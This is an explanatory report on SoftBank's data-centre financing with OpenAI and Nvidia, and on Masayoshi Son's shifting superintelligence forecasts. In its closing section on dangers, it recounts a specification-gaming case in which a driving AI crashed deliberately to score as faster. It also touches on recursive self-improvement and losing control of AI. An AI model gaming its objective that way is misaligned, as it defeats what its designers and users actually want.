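1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Nvidia owes nothing before this point.
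2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
3. If it fails, it tries to sell the property.
4. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall, up to a total of $105 billion.
5. OpenAI has to repay Nvidia.

Suppose Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $90 billion and the best buyer offered $50 billion. Nvidia would pay SB Energy $40 billion and then claim that amount from OpenAI. If OpenAI were bankrupt, Nvidia would probably recover only part of it. Any loss beyond the guarantee would fall first on SB Energy's shareholders, chiefly SoftBank, and then on SB Energy's lenders.

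Accounts differ slightly on what the guarantee covers. Fortune (2026) says it also supports some lease and power payments, whereas Dina stresses that it covers the buildings' value, not OpenAI's rent. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, which draws on Nvidia's quarterly report, lists power and transmission costs as covered. The guarantee may therefore cover more than buildings, but the $105 billion limit applies to all of it.

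In return for its guarantee, Nvidia becomes the exclusive supplier of computing equipment for at least the first half of the campus. Nvidia can extend the guarantee to the rest of the site. If it does not, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's report on the prospectus. That could be difficult, since few companies could credibly promise tens of billions of dollars and fewer have Nvidia's incentive to do so.

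The guarantee protects SoftBank less than its size suggests. OpenAI would most likely default during a slump in demand for AI, when other tenants were scarce and data centres were selling cheaply. SoftBank would lose heavily on its 13% stake in OpenAI just as its subsidiary lost its main customer. Nvidia would have to pay out on the guarantee while its chip sales were falling.

Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The November prospectus gives the figure as $3 billion. Nvidia would spend half on shares alongside the stock market listing and half on a "prepaid forward", in which it pays first and receives its shares later. Nvidia's shareholding is subject to the completion of both deals, according to a passage from the prospectus reproduced by Renaissance Capital.

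### The postponed listing and OpenAI's own chips

SB Energy published its prospectus at the start of September and hoped to list its shares that month. The banks could not find enough buyers at the valuation it wanted, $50 billion or more, according to 卜's *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*, a Chinese-language account of New York Times reporting. SB Energy arranged a call on which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the case for the Ohio project, but some investors took the call itself as a sign of trouble.

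The company moved the listing to October and then considered waiting until December or 2027, as The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported. By then investors had become warier of the whole industry. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026) mentions that yields on some bonds of the AI cloud company CoreWeave had risen sharply and that Firmus, an Australian competitor, had withdrawn its listing. SB Energy was still private in early December.

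OpenAI is also in talks to install about 300 MW of its custom Jalapeño chips in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*. OpenAI designed the chip with Broadcom for inference, which means running AI models that have already been trained. The companies have not named a site, but the first half of the Ohio campus is unlikely because of Nvidia's exclusive rights.

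东方财富网's *OpenAI计划打造定制芯片数据中心 已与软银旗下SB Energy开始洽谈* (2026) adds that SB Energy would borrow several billion dollars for the project at an interest rate in the teens, while OpenAI would only pay rent. Lenders evidently see a lot of risk in a building with OpenAI as its tenant and no announced guarantee from Nvidia so far. The rent would have to be considerably higher relative to construction costs than SB Energy expects from its existing contracts.

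### SoftBank's loss in July–September 2026

SoftBank Group lost ¥1.12 trillion (about $7 billion) in July–September 2026, partly because of its data-centre plans, which led it to write down the value of power equipment in the United States. It also made a paper loss when shares in the chipmaker Intel fell. SoftBank had agreed to buy $2 billion of Intel shares in August 2025.

Dow Jones stressed the equipment charges and OpenAI's flat valuation, while other coverage gave more weight to Intel. These explanations are compatible, but the equipment write-down matters more for judging Stargate, because the Intel loss would reverse if the shares recovered and has nothing to do with how well SoftBank builds data centres.

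Despite the loss, SoftBank plans to develop 5 GW of data centres in France, about six times the capacity SB Energy has under construction in the United States.

### Opposition, power and circular financing

Local opposition has affected several sites. Besides the ban in Lordstown, Epoch AI notes resistance in Michigan. In New Mexico, residents object to the effects on water and air, and the state land office refused to approve a gas pipeline for the campus. The $18 billion in loans for that project have reportedly traded at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, so some lenders would rather take a loss than wait for repayment.

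The companies have responded with money and promises. NVIDIA (2026) announced an initial $80 million community fund for Pike County and said the project would pay for its own power infrastructure. OpenAI plans to use a closed-loop cooling system there, which needs no water refills. Two days after the midterm elections in November, OpenAI published a National Community Compact and began to call its data centres "compute campuses". But the compact covers future campuses that OpenAI owns, which seems to exclude those it rents from SB Energy.

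Electricity takes longer to secure. New gas turbines can take years to arrive, so developers are buying alternatives. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes Crusoe buying turbines originally made for aircraft to avoid a seven-year wait, and Vantage ordering more than 670 engines for Shackelford County. SB Energy develops power and data centres together, which reduces its dependence on the grid. But in Ohio, it has to complete a vast power project as well as what would be by far its largest data centre. At least 92% of the power project would be gas-fired, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026).

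Investors worry most about the same few companies financing one another. SoftBank owns part of OpenAI and most of SB Energy. OpenAI has invested in SB Energy and holds warrants in the company. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, is investing in SB Energy, and is guaranteeing buildings that will hold its own chips. After reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion, its shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune.

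Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the charge of circular financing in a post quoted by State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent*: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." OpenAI does owe the rent, and it has substantial revenue from customers outside this group. However, 东方财富网 cites a report that OpenAI will lose about $45 billion this year, up from an earlier forecast of $25 billion. With losses that large, it needs investors' money to pay its bills, and SoftBank is one of its largest investors. Money that SoftBank borrows to buy OpenAI shares could therefore return to SoftBank's subsidiary as rent. Once all the contracted buildings are open, that rent would average about $22 billion a year, more than two-fifths of OpenAI's current annualised revenue, not including the cost of chips.

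## Son's predictions about superintelligence

Son justifies SoftBank's borrowing and building with his belief that superintelligence is close. He has predicted it in various forms since 2010 and has moved his predicted date from 2047 to about 2028. He has also changed what he means by it, so the dates in this table do not all refer to the same thing.

| When and where | What he predicted | How he defined it | Date he gave |
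|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010, shareholders' meeting | Chips that outdo the brain | More transistors on a chip than the brain has cells, then 100,000 times as many | 2018, then 2040 |
| November 2010, *Wall Street Journal* interview | Thinking machines | Like humans in perception, emotion and function | 2030 to 2040 |
| February 2017, Mobile World Congress, Barcelona | The singularity | Computers overtake humans and reach an IQ of 10,000 | 2047 |
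| October 2023, SoftBank World, Tokyo | AGI | Ten times the intelligence of all humanity | Within ten years, or by 2030 |
| October 2023, same speech | ASI | 10,000 times human intelligence | About 2043 |
| June 2024, shareholders' meeting | AGI | One to ten times smarter than humans | 2027 to 2029 |
| June 2024, annual message | ASI | 10,000 times human intelligence | About 2034 |
| October 2024, investment conference, Riyadh | ASI | 10,000 times smarter than a human brain | 2035 |
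| 1 June 2026, CNBC interview | Superintelligence | "Exponentially smarter than all of us" | By about mid-2028 |
| 24 June 2026, shareholders' meeting and annual message | ASI | 10,000 times smarter than a human, and guided by wisdom | The next decade |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as a human in all areas. The singularity is the point at which computers surpass human intelligence and keep improving.

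### From 2047 to 2028

Son based his first forecast on a comparison between the number of transistors on a chip and the number of cells in the human brain. In *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision*, Son (2010) put the number of brain cells at 30 billion and expected a single chip to have more transistors than that by 2018. According to SoftBank Group's *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*, a written version of the same talk, he treated a brain cell and a transistor as equivalent because both switch on and off. A chip had about 3 billion transistors in 2010. A millionfold increase over 30 years would make that 3 quadrillion, or 100,000 for every brain cell.

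Chips passed 30 billion transistors around the time he expected, but this did not make them intelligent. A brain cell has thousands of connections of varying strength, so it is much more than a switch. Son was more perceptive about software. He described "brain computers" that would collect their own data and work out their own algorithms, which fairly describes how AI later developed. That November he expected humanlike machines in 20 or 30 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Softbank's Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010).

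By 2017, Son was predicting that the singularity would arrive by 2047 (HuffPost UK's *Softbank's Masayoshi Son Thinks AI Will Be Smarter Than Humans*). Total Telecom (2017) reports that he gave this belief as his reason for buying Arm and launching the first Vision Fund.

After ChatGPT appeared, Son predicted much earlier dates. Reuters (2023) reported that he expected AGI within 10 years and ASI in 20, and that he thought nobody else believed AGI would come within a decade. He was wrong about what others believed. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that developers were "very close" to surpassing human intelligence.

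Eight months later Son halved his estimate of the wait for ASI to about ten years. He also lowered his definition of AGI. In 2023 he had defined it as ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, but in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) wrote that it would only match a human genius. He predicted AGI in "less than ten years" there, and in three to five years at the shareholders' meeting, according to Quartz. In Riyadh that October he said ASI was "coming in 2035" (The National, 2024) and would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, according to Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024).

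Then in June 2026 he told CNBC that superintelligence would arrive within two years. He said he had been cautious in 2024 because people would have been shocked, as 凤凰网 relayed, and that he had privately expected it in four years rather than ten. Both timelines lead to 2028, so if he remembers correctly, only his public forecast has changed. SoftBank's shareholders had read "about ten years" in a message he signed. The difference between his public and private forecasts is a good reason not to treat any of his public dates as his best estimate.

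The new date is not entirely firm either. Three weeks later, Son told shareholders that realising ASI "in the next decade" was the main challenge, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). He may have meant that it would take SoftBank longer to build a business on ASI than it would take someone to invent it.

### What "10,000 times smarter" means

There is no scale for measuring 10,000 times human intelligence. IQ measures how a person compares with other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The highest score among 8 billion people should be around 195. The IQ of 10,000 in Son's 2017 prediction would be 660 standard deviations above average, and it is hard to see what test could produce it.

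Son sometimes treats the 10,000 figure as a ratio of results. His 2024 message suggests that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, but some accidents have little to do with how clever the driver is. And 10,000 copies of a human-level AI might do the work of 10,000 people without any of them being smarter than a person. Son has not said which of these results he would accept as meeting his prediction. He usually compares ASI with a human or a human brain, but *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) has him comparing it with the most intelligent person on the planet.

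SoftBank (2023) published a more usable definition, AI that surpasses humans at every task and problem, which people could check one task at a time. Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the telecoms subsidiary SoftBank Corp., said a year later that humans may become unable to measure intelligence with known methods (SoftBank (2024)). If he is right, nobody will be able to confirm that AI has reached the multiple of human intelligence that Son predicted.

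Son also told CNBC that AI would overtake humans in 70% to 80% of subjects within the next few years, according to IT之家's *软银孙正义：OpenAI正用AI设计AI模型，ASI未来2年到来* (2026). That is a much weaker forecast, and AI could fulfil it without meeting either of SoftBank's definitions of ASI.

In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) added a moral condition to his definition of ASI, writing that it "cannot just be high intelligence" and must work in harmony with human reason and morality. In 2010 he already wanted superintelligent computers to have kindness and love, which he thought would help people keep control of them. But putting morality into the definition causes confusion, because a brilliant but harmful AI would not count as ASI. It also makes the claim that ASI will benefit people partly true by definition, so the claim is not evidence about whether the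 AI that companies build will be moral. His two-year forecast seems to be about intelligence alone.

### The argument from AI that designs AI

Son's case for 2028 has three steps, which he set out in the CNBC interview:

1. An AI model is already designing a future OpenAI model.
2. The same will happen at the other leading developers, and human engineers will no longer be smart enough to design the next model.
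3. Each model will then produce a smarter one, and superintelligence will follow within two years.

Son based the opening claim on conversations with Sam Altman and OpenAI's engineers. When Quartz (2026) asked OpenAI about it, the company would not discuss unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 model that it called its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Early versions of that model had helped diagnose problems in its training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results. This is real help with research, but humans could still have been making all the main design decisions. Son may have heard about something more advanced.

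This kind of help has grown quickly at Anthropic, whose Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Anthropic said that it did not yet have an AI that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, but warned that this capability "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

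In a research paper published in June, OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This supports the direction of Son's argument, but neither company said that its engineers could no longer keep up.

The last step is the weakest, because a new model requires chips, electricity and time for experiments and training as well as a smarter designer. Son wrote in 2024 that a shortage of power could be the biggest bottleneck. If those inputs grow slowly, each generation could improve on the last without the pace becoming explosive. But better designs could also get more out of the same chips, which would support Son's prediction. He has not published any estimate of how these effects balance, so his argument gives a reason why superintelligence might come quickly but does not justify the two-year timeline.

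Researchers have produced more detailed forecasts. In late 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Son's prediction has a similar date and relies on the same mechanism.

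### How the forecast supports the strategy

Son wants SoftBank to become the world's leading "ASI platform provider", a company on which the rest of the industry depends. His 2026 message names four areas in which it must lead:

- **AI models**, through OpenAI.
- **Chips**, through Arm.
- **Infrastructure**, through the data centres and power projects in Ohio and France.
- **Robots**, including the robotics business that SoftBank agreed to buy from the Swiss company ABB in October 2025.

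He compares these to the four corners in the board game Othello. An Othello player who takes a corner can never lose it, so the comparison makes SoftBank's position look more secure than it is. SoftBank has a strong hold on Arm, but it has only a minority stake in OpenAI, and a competitor could overtake OpenAI. In robotics, Son told shareholders that SoftBank had begun using robots to make robots, and that he thought it was the first in the world to do so at scale (AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026)). He gave no production figures.

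If Son's date is right, superintelligence will arrive years before SoftBank finishes the Ohio campus, part of the infrastructure he calls essential to it. The campus could still be very profitable, since people would need computers to run such an AI, but it would do much less to help create it.

His financial target is a net asset value (NAV) of ¥1 quadrillion in 2042, or about $6.2 trillion at the exchange rate he used. NAV is the value of SoftBank's holdings minus its net debt, and it stood at ¥74 trillion on 23 June 2026. The growth needed over 16 years is:

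(1,000 ÷ 74)^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 17.7% a year

Son points out that NAV grew 15-fold from 1994 to 2010 and 25-fold from 2010 to 2026, or about 18% and 22% a year. The target looks modest next to those rates, partly because the starting figure is unusually high. NAV was only about ¥31 trillion in June 2025, and a year later SoftBank's Arm shares alone were worth ¥55 trillion. From the 2025 level, reaching the same target would take growth of almost 23% a year for 17 years. Such growth is also harder to sustain for a company worth trillions of dollars than for one worth a few billion.

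In July 2026, Son told SoftBank's annual conference that the AI industry would need $5 trillion (¥800 trillion) of investment a year by 2040. He said this would be "a rounding error" if AI revenue reached 20% of world GDP. Stanciuc (2026), in *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, notes that Son did not explain the $5 trillion figure.

In *It all began with a photo*, his June 2025 message to SoftBank Group shareholders, Son equated 5% of world GDP in ten years' time with about ¥1,300 trillion. On that basis, 20% of world GDP would be ¥5,200 trillion, and investment would take about 15% of revenue. An industry with high profit margins could afford this. But the 20% share is the most doubtful part of the forecast. It is four times what he had expected the leading ASI companies to earn by 2035.

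### Whether his record makes him believable

Son benefits when people believe his predictions, because the prospect of superintelligence in 2028 makes OpenAI and Arm shares look more valuable and lenders more willing to finance SoftBank. He gave the CNBC interview while SoftBank was still borrowing to buy OpenAI shares.

Son's defenders can reply that he has staked SoftBank on his forecast. He said in 2025 that he was "going all in", and he is the company's largest shareholder. He was also predicting superintelligence long before he had OpenAI shares to promote, and some researchers have since arrived at similar dates. This is good evidence that he believes the forecast but weaker evidence that it is right, since he was just as committed to WeWork.

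Son's earlier technology forecasts have had mixed results. Reuters judged in 2023 that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, but not those about the "internet of things", the connection of everyday objects to the internet. In February 2017 he said that Arm would deliver about a trillion chips for such objects over 20 years, an average of 50 billion a year (Reuters (2017)). SoftBank's totals imply that customers shipped about 25 billion Arm-based chips of every kind a year between the end of 2023 and mid-2025.

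Son rejects the idea that AI is a bubble. He called such talk "blasphemy against AI" in June 2026 and "absurd" in July. He argues that AI is now where the internet was in its early years, when doubters also thought technology companies were overvalued, and that anyone who could go back to that time would buy their shares. At a meeting in June, he gave Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Yahoo as examples, according to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*.

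Yahoo's early investors did extremely well until 2000, after which the company lost most of its value. SoftBank's shares fell about 90% within a year of their peak in February 2000, according to The Next Web (2026). Son was right that the internet would change the world, but his shareholders still lost most of their money. He could also be right about superintelligence and still have paid too much for OpenAI. Even a delay of several years in its arrival could hurt SoftBank because the company has so much debt.

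### His views on the dangers

The 2010 slides included an example of AI going wrong. A computer-controlled car meant to drive fast had learned to crash into the course because this made it faster. AI researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system does well on what its designers measured without doing what they wanted. Son also expected people to ask whether they would lose control of computers.

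Son has generally been optimistic about the answer. In 2025 he wrote that an AI more capable than humans could pose significant risks if it lacked empathy, but that he did not believe AI was "that foolish", since humanity had created and nurtured it. This is a weak argument, because the car was also created by its designers and still did something they did not want.

Son sounded more worried on 4 October 2026, when he said in Kyoto that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He was speaking beside Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*, reports that Son called on countries to build trust so that they could control the threat together. He said people no longer had the luxury of fighting one another. His appeal was general, with no indication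 of what countries should agree to or who would enforce it. Kratsios launched a 17-country declaration at the same event, but it was about using the technology for scientific research.

In an interview that nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarised nine days after the Kyoto speech, Son reportedly argued for speeding AI up, with "good" AI agents to counter cyberattacks and misbehaviour, and rules like those for cars. The summary seems to mix in another speaker's remarks, so the details are uncertain. Anthropic, by contrast, has said that slowing development "would likely be a good thing" if the leading developers did it together.

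Good agents and traffic-style rules might deal with many criminals and careless users. They would help less if the most capable AI were itself the problem, because the agents guarding it would be weaker or might share its faults. Son says in his 2026 message that ASI must be moral, but the message does not include safety research among SoftBank's four priorities or commit money to it. SoftBank also has little formal power at OpenAI, so Son has little say over how OpenAI makes its models safe.
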